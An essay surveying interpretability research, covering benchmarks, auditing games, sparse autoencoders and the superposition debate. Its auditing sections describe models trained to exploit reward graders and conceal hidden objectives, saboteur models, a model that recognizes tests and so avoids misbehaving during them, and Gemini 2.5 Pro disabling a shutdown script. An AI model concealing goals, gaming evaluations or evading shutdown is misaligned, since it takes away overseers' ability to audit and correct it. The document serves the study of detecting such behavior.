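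The second track is about variables. A researcher proposes that the model computes something, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and submits a way of rewriting the activations together with the part that is supposed to hold the variable. The score is usually the percentage of interchange interventions that give the predicted output. These are some of the results, averaged over layers:

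| What the researchers patched | Position of the answer (Gemma 2) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried digit in addition (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it constructs its directions by optimizing the benchmark's own measure. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since the same procedure selected the relevant ones from each. Autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, and often worse. The benchmark tested only variables that people had already thought of, so this result is weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can reveal features that nobody expected.

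Without an answer key, the low scores for the carried digit are ambiguous. They could mean that the methods missed the variable, or that Llama doesn't add by carrying, and Mueller and colleagues allow for both. High scores can also be ambiguous. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition on this benchmark substantially improved the results for variables by using non-linear methods. Private test data guards against memorized examples, but it doesn't address Sutter's objection that a complicated mapping may do the computation itself.

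### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a flaw that others have deliberately trained into a model. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, an automatic grader that makes mistakes. Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a language model about mistakes such graders supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing the grader and not just a set of separate habits.

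Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The game showed that investigators can uncover a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence for any one technique. Only four teams took part, and the successful ones had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result doesn't show how much of their success came from examining the model's internals and how much from reading the data. The invented documents in that data also described the grader's mistakes directly. The training data of a model that picked up a similar objective by accident might contain nothing so revealing.

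People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. Bricken and colleagues warn that the success rates may be unrepresentative because they had also used this game to develop the agents.

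### AuditBench

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version invents citations about AI safety, and another quietly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it.

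The models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They trained half the models only on examples of good concealment. For the other half, they also penalized confessions, which worked better. They report that before this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those that had learned from conversations in about 9%. With the penalty, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

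The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of audits (the March 2026 announcement gave an earlier figure of about 37%). The most useful additional tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, from many different openings written by a helper model. Without the helper, the agent never used the tool in two-thirds of its audits, and it did no better than with chat alone.

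Tools that look inside the model helped less. On models trained on documents without a penalty for confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In one favorable case, the agent discovered a model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, that model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 audits.

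Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the behavior from documents, probably because they reproduced something like those documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been penalized for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A high score therefore shows only that a tool works on behaviors planted in a certain way. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which planting method produces models most like future ones, and recommend testing tools on models made with many methods.

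A more general worry is that researchers usually plant a behavior by adding a short, narrow stage of training to a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's representations, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes advantage of this. One of its two methods subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the dominant direction of change. This is a sensible way to check a fine-tuned model, but it may not help with a flaw that the original model already had.

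### The case for and against benchmarks

A benchmark can narrow a field's attention to the tasks it contains. ACDC, InterpBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark have all used the sentence about Mary, John and the store as a test. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead researchers to improve their methods only for those tasks, and they deliberately added two tasks that had received little or no attention. Olah and Jermyn's objection to early measurement also applies here.

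Benchmark results can also discourage whole lines of work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AuditBench* expected less from new white-box methods (those that look inside the model) because of the findings, but noted that researchers had not explored much of the space. The benchmark is only modest evidence for lowering expectations. It tested a handful of such methods, mostly through one small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well.

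A more specific gap is that AuditBench does not test for false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behavior, and the agent is not penalized for wrong guesses if one of its ten is right. A real auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models as negative controls in a blind game, alongside three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A person who reviewed an automated agent's tests of the models' behavior classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. The test was easy in one respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

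The best argument for benchmarks is that they have produced results their designers had no obvious reason to want. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, yet its researchers helped show that prompting tools beat interpretability tools on AuditBench. Known answers also let researchers see where an audit went wrong. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the auditing agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. If the researchers had not planted the behavior, they could easily have concluded that the autoencoder had found nothing useful.

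## Sparse autoencoders and the test of usefulness

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers changed how they judged sparse autoencoders, although the basic method stayed much the same. At first they mainly asked whether an autoencoder's features made sense to people. By the end of 2025, some of the researchers who had worked most on sparse autoencoders were asking whether they could do anything that a simpler method couldn't.

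### What the training rewards

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wanted better units of analysis than neurons. They studied a small transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis would explain such neurons. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which works if only a few features are present at a time. If this is right, researchers should look for many more directions than there are neurons, and expect few of them to be active on any one input.

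A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction in activation space, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Suppose an autoencoder can describe some activations either with two features of strengths 3 and 2, leaving an error of 1, or with 20 features of strength 1 each, leaving an error of 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 2.2, so training favors the description with two features. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 1.05 and 0.4, so training favors the one with 20.

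This objective does not reward features for being meaningful to people. Researchers hope that short descriptions will also be meaningful, but they have to test that separately.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. More powerful methods of finding sparse descriptions existed, but the team worried that these might recover features that the model itself could not access, the same worry researchers had about powerful probes. The team also looked for a metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

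### Chosen features, ratings and steering

Without such a number, Bricken and colleagues relied on several kinds of evidence. They examined a few features in detail, checking that each feature's effect on the model's output fitted the inputs that activated it. This check could have failed, because the training objective ignores how later parts of the model use a feature. To find out whether typical features were interpretable too, one of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, and scored the features much higher.

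Nobody can rate millions of features by hand, so researchers automated the job. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of bridges". A model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Because these simulations take a lot of computation, later researchers often gave the model an easier task, such as deciding whether highlighted tokens fit the explanation.

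Automated scores are more repeatable than one expert's ratings. However, a high score shows only that a short description predicts when the feature fires. The model might still not use the feature.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

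Researchers call this kind of intervention *steering*. It is better evidence than a list of passages about bridges because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder is the best way to find such a direction. A researcher who already wants to study the bridge could instead average the model's activations on passages about it and subtract the average for other passages. If the goal is only to make the model talk about the bridge, a prompt asking it to do so could be enough.

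### Scores that flatter

To see how much of a model's behavior an autoencoder preserves, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure the *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. They often report the result as "loss recovered". Suppose that the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 10 when they set the whole layer to zero, and is 3.3 with the autoencoder inserted. Then

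loss recovered = 1 − (3.3 − 3.0) / (10 − 3.0) ≈ 96%

The score is high mainly because zeroing the layer severely damages the model's performance. An increase of 0.3 in the loss can still be serious, because developers need much more computing power to reduce the loss even slightly. If lowering the loss from 3.3 to 3.0 would take ten times the training compute, the model with the autoencoder inserted performs about as well as one trained with 90% less compute.

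Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best reported result he knew of was about a tenth, from an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. These figures are rough because he extrapolated from general trends and most papers did not report enough to make the conversion. An autoencoder that loses this much might still be useful for finding things, but the 96% figure does not mean that researchers could explain 96% of what the layer does.

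Averaging explanation scores can also mislead. In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, 990 might each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, while the other ten each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The average score would be 0.89, but a typical token would activate about five of the low-scoring features and usually none of the high-scoring ones. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires lowers the average to 0.12. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, describe an extreme case of this kind and recommend reporting both averages.

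Even a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex tried k-means, a standard method that groups activations and replaces each with its group's average. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better ones, so an explained variance of 80% would be unremarkable. StefanHex describes this as a weekend experiment and doesn't count it as evidence for or against autoencoders.

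Artificial data allows a more direct test, because researchers know which features they put in. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger artificial datasets in which features overlap and occur together, as they probably do in language models. One design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features. Real activations may have a different structure, so the 7–9% figure may not apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, reasonably, that a design is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails on data built so that every feature is a direction.

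### Features of a random transformer

If explanation scores measure what a model has learned, they should fall when researchers replace the weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this negative control to the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of the models:

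| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random weights | Redrew all the weights at random, keeping their typical size |
| Random weights, trained vocabulary | Did the same, but kept the learned numbers that represent each token |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Random input | Kept the trained model, but gave it new random numbers each time a token occurred |

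For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random, had a version of Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and tested whether that model could use the explanations to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In many settings, the three versions with random or untrained weights scored about as well as the trained model. With random input the scores were close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure.

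This is probably because each word still produces similar activations whenever it occurs, as in the random copy of BERT. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that fires on "bridge", and such a feature is very easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, whereas features in the random models mostly kept responding to just one or a few tokens. So they say that autoencoders may well find learned features, but that average explanation scores don't prove it.

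Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control on their one-layer transformer, and their scores did separate the trained model from the random one. In Heap's study, the gap between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models. Scores that passed this control on a small model therefore might not pass it on the larger models that researchers most wanted to understand.

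### Autoencoders against simple baselines

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built *SAEBench* (2025) to evaluate autoencoders in several ways, such as using them to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier or make a model forget a topic. They found that improvements in the usual scores did not reliably lead to better results on such tasks.

One of their measures covers *feature absorption*, in which greater sparsity can make a feature less reliable. Suppose that one feature fires on words beginning with S and another fires on "short". Using both features to represent "short" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than folding the information about its first letter into the "short" feature. The S feature then stops firing on "short", and a researcher who trusts its label will be wrong about that word.

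These comparisons still rank autoencoders mainly against each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared them with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions in which they thought meaningful features should help, such as few examples, many wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. They also tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results. This second test is fairer than a direct comparison, because a method that usually does worse could still be useful if it did better in predictable cases. Autoencoders sometimes did better on single datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement.

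*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible.

*AxBench* (2025) tested methods for steering and concept detection on two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model graded each response on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score was close to zero if any of the three grades was, so a response that expressed the concept in incoherent text scored badly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detection, a direction computed from the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept did better than autoencoder features.

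A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It used AxBench's ratings on text from several Stack Exchange forums and two layers of one Gemma 2 model. This result is enough to refute a claim that autoencoders are always worse at steering, but it is much weaker evidence that they are usually better.

Smith and colleagues chose the practical task of recognizing prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to avoid learning accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Others looked harmful but were not, such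 as prompts that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues measured the probability that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

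Training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that mattered.

The task made it hard to show an improvement, since no method can visibly beat a score of 0.999. Smith and colleagues would have counted coming close with a different method as a success, but the autoencoders didn't do so on unfamiliar prompts. The reason is unclear. The autoencoder may have missed the features that matter, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would be a poor tool for this task. After these results and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort to other research.

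### Finding what nobody has labeled

The defenders' best reply is that probing and steering are the wrong tests for sparse autoencoders. A researcher can train a probe for harmful intent only after thinking of that concept and collecting labeled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

Smith and colleagues saw this happen in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe in the final comparison benefited from the use of an autoencoder.

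But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could often reveal such flaws too. For example, a researcher can train an ordinary probe, run it over a large collection of text, and read the passages that activate it most. If these are all questions, the flaw is obvious. This finding weakens the case for using autoencoders to check a labeled dataset, but it is less relevant when a researcher is examining a model and has no labels to train a probe.

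The evidence on discovery is more favorable but also less systematic. Researchers have used autoencoders to find that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. Autoencoders also helped researchers uncover the model's hidden objective in the auditing game, although the training data in that game contained unusually direct clues. Discovery is also hard to score, because researchers seldom know how many important features an autoencoder missed.

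### The pragmatic standard

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which used their experience with autoencoders to make a general argument about how to judge interpretability research. They had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, they couldn't say what a given error meant or how low it needed to be. They felt they had learned much more from tasks on which an autoencoder could clearly fail.

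They recommend starting with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a *proxy task*, which is an objective test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about whether the work was getting closer to the goal. They then recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a linear probe, and using complicated methods only if these fail.

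Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's pre-release tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic researchers found a direction associated with that recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction. The experiment exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, although the direction might also have contained something related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the increase. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely.

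In another case, the researchers needed no access to the model's internals. While solving a series of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A detailed study of circuits would have taken much more work and might not have given a clearer answer.

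A proxy task can also be a prediction. If a researcher's account of a model implies that an intervention will have a certain effect, testing for that effect meets the standard. Wang and colleagues' prediction that an extra mention of Mary would confuse GPT-2 small is an example, though Nanda and colleagues would want a more convincing link to safety before spending time on so small a model.

They concede in advance that researchers who optimize for a proxy may lose sight of the goal, an objection that *Balancing Rigor and Utility* presses further. A lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", and miss every lie by a model that doesn't. Their remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. That depends on judgment, so the standard doesn't replace the researcher's taste with a fixed procedure.

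Methods that work on current models may also fail on later ones. One way to extract a secret from a model is to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works well today, but a commenter on the post expects more capable models to detect the trick. If so, a contest held now would favor a method that will fail when it is most needed. The commenter suggests testing methods on models that researchers have taught about such tricks. Nanda agreed that this was worthwhile for narrow questions but doubted that general exploration of such artificial models would reveal much about real ones.

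*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the baselines themselves. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than prompting, so if researchers judge both by the same task score, only work that raises the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This warning about incentives seems right, but it is less persuasive as a defense of any particular method, since someone who claims to understand a model better should be able to name a prediction which that understanding makes possible.

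Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues for research with no practical aim, using Galileo's telescope as an example. Venetian glassmakers ground lenses for spectacles, and the Venetian Senate valued the telescope because it revealed distant ships, but nobody had a practical reason to point it at Jupiter. The example is good, though Bau chose it because the curiosity paid off. A reader pointed out that Galileo was pursuing a serious question about the solar system, and Bau revised the text to say so. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should work without a practical aim, but think too many already do. They advise setting a time limit on exploration, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that the findings help with.

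The most direct disagreement is over whether to give up on full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published four days after the DeepMind post, argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. It also argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. For instance, researchers could replace a model's activations with the values predicted from their written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. This would combine the explanation score with the reconstruction test, and a feature with a vague explanation could no longer pass.

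The team's recent work offers some support. They trained new models with very few connections and could explain simple behaviors with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the indirect-object circuit has 26 whole attention heads. But these were small models built to be easy to interpret, and the author admits in the post that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that such work will succeed, but they want it to be one approach among many, and they want its supporters to show along the way that they have found something true and important.

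## One disputed example re-examined

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed single neurons were too tangled to study directly. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) did a lot to spread that belief through two observations about InceptionV1. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, argued that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted both observations.

### A car among the dogs

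Olah and colleagues described a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They denied that it was responding to something subtle these have in common, citing generated images that showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

The other observation was a circuit in InceptionV1, where a neuron in one layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues followed its connections into the next layer and found that it excites several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This was odd because the network already had a good car detector. They suggested that this saves space, since a particular combination of active dog neurons could represent a car without a neuron reserved for cars. A later layer could then recover the car from that combination. Mix-ups would be rare because a car and a dog seldom occupy the same patch of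 a photograph. They called this arrangement superposition.

For this to work, the network has to encode information about the car in the dog neurons, and a later part of the network has to decode it. The weights between the two layers show only the encoding.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, gave the idea a theory. The simplest case has two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a network that can pass on only one number. It can store

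h = a − b

and recover a as max(0, h) and b as max(0, −h). If only a is present, h is 1 and the network recovers a correctly. If only b is present, h is −1 and it recovers b. If both are present, h is 0 and it loses both. When each feature occurs independently in one input out of 100, they coincide in one out of 10,000, so the network makes a mistake that often. If it had stored a alone, it would have missed b about once in every 100 inputs.

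Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learned such arrangements. When the features were nearly always present, the networks represented only as many as they had dimensions. When the features were rare, the networks represented more, for example by placing five features in two dimensions like the corners of a pentagon. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, researchers responded by extracting the features from the compressed activations or by designing networks that are less likely to compress them.

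The experiments proved that training can produce superposition. They could not show how often it happens in a real network, because Elhage and colleagues had chosen the features and made them rare. In their main experiments, the compressed layer also lacked the step that sets negative totals to zero, so it was not much like a layer of neurons. Readers still had to rely on the example of the car and the dogs for evidence that real neurons hide features in this way.

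### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, writes that the circuit was the only one of its kind the team showed, and the only one he ever saw. He says that no later neuron reads the combination in which the network was supposed to have hidden the car. He now regards the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that occurs in both cats and cars.

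He calls his more general explanation *recursive generalization*. In this account, a neuron first detects one pattern, then also comes to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

That seems right for "diy", but the same reasoning could explain away almost any combination of meanings. If a neuron in a language model fired for both cats and cars, someone could say that it had started by detecting the letters "ca". Cammarata answers that he has watched neurons develop during training. Such observations do make individual cases testable, because the intermediate stages should appear in the right order. A neuron that picked up two distant meanings at once, with no intermediate stages, would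 be a counterexample.

He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original model, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He now considers 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, its late layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he could find seemed to be extending to related concepts rather than responding to random ones.

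The experiment across a 300-fold range of network sizes is the most interesting of these, because the two explanations predict different things about small networks. If superposition is the explanation, a network with fewer neurons should have to combine more unrelated things in each one. Cammarata found instead that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger networks it was replaced by several neurons for specific cars. The result would be more convincing if raters reached the same view of the neurons without knowing each network's size or which explanation was being tested.

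For language models, he gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in models like this can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

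The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between those studies and the new audit, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. He writes that he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

In one of Cammarata's examples, an automated tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated functions. He looked more closely and found that in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text. He is probably right about this neuron. But in the earlier work on curve detectors, he had also resolved disagreements about neuron 3b:379 in the neuron's favor, and always doing so would make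 neurons look very clean whether or not they are.

*Media Monitor* paraphrases several skeptical reactions collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits, and that he didn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

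"Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model part in October. The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis, and the measurements came three weeks after the article.

### The companion paper

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on the essay. But it states in advance how neurons could have failed: they might have had no identifiable role, responded strongly to many things that no short description could cover, or been impossible to describe precisely enough to predict.

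AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model then worked only from these descriptions. In the simulation test, for example, it guessed a neuron's activation on every token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these guesses in the model containing the neuron. If removing a neuron does 100 units of damage and an ideal simulation could undo 80 of them, a score of 73% means the guesses undid about 58.

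The last column of the table concerns the old worry about cats and cars.

| Test | Result | Could a neuron with two unrelated jobs pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass | Loss rose by 2.9% | Yes, if it fires strongly but rarely for both |
| Predict from the description whether a passage makes the neuron fire | 95% accuracy against random text | Yes, if the description lists both jobs |
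| Simulate strong activations token by token | Undid 73% of the damage that could be undone | Yes, for the same reason |
| Write text that excites the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens | Yes, since text for either job would do |

The four tests show that people can describe neurons usefully, which many researchers had doubted. They do not show whether the things in a description belong together. Random text is also an easy comparison. Because strong firings are rare, even a model that is right 95% of the time could be wrong about most of the passages it picks out.

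Tigges and colleagues examine whether neurons do unrelated jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drive each firing and how it affects later neurons. They group firings that work in the same way into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others had only a few. They say some neurons really are polysemantic.

This claim is more careful than "already clean", and it is also a different claim. Two passages on different subjects can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as secondary, with good reason, because people disagree about what counts as one concept. A neuron could therefore be polysemantic by the standard of 2020 and have one mode by the standard of 2026. Their appendix discusses a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Both words end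 in "ado", which may explain the pairing, or may be the kind of link that one can always find afterwards.

### Whether the team misread its own example

Anyone can still download the network and inspect the same weights that Olah and colleagues saw in 2020, but Cammarata now interprets them differently.

The evidence on the cat-and-car neuron consists of two readings of similar pictures, and the later reading isn't necessarily better. Drawings could settle the question, as drawn arcs did for the curve detectors. If the neuron responds to the V shape, a bare V on a plain background should excite it, and photographs of cats and cars should lose most of their effect when someone edits out the V. The V also has to account for the cat legs. If the neuron still fired for both the edited cats and the edited cars, the 2020 reading would look right.

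The circuit is easier to judge because Cammarata specifically claims that nothing uses the combination. A researcher could show the network photographs of cars, remove the combination from the dog neurons, and see whether the later layers become worse at recognizing cars. A clear drop in recognition would support the old account, provided it didn't come from general damage to the dog neurons. No drop would favor the new account, although other car neurons might make up for the loss.

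It is already fairly clear that the field gave the circuit too much weight, because one example can't show that something is common. Cammarata says he knows of no second published circuit of the right shape, an awkward admission about his own paper. Others can refute him by pointing to one.

### Whether superposition is false

Even if the team misread both examples, superposition could still be common elsewhere. Elhage's evidence came from small networks, and Bricken and colleagues described a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer language model, so neither finding depended on InceptionV1.

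It also matters where in the network superposition is supposed to occur. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, but not in the neurons themselves. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for example, the MLP layers have 36,864 neurons in total, or 48 for every number in the residual stream. The neurons' outputs therefore have to overlap there, whereas nothing comparable forces two features to share a neuron.

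If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and superposition could still be a good description of the running list, which many autoencoders take as their input. Her argument is mostly theoretical, and she limits it to networks near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress.

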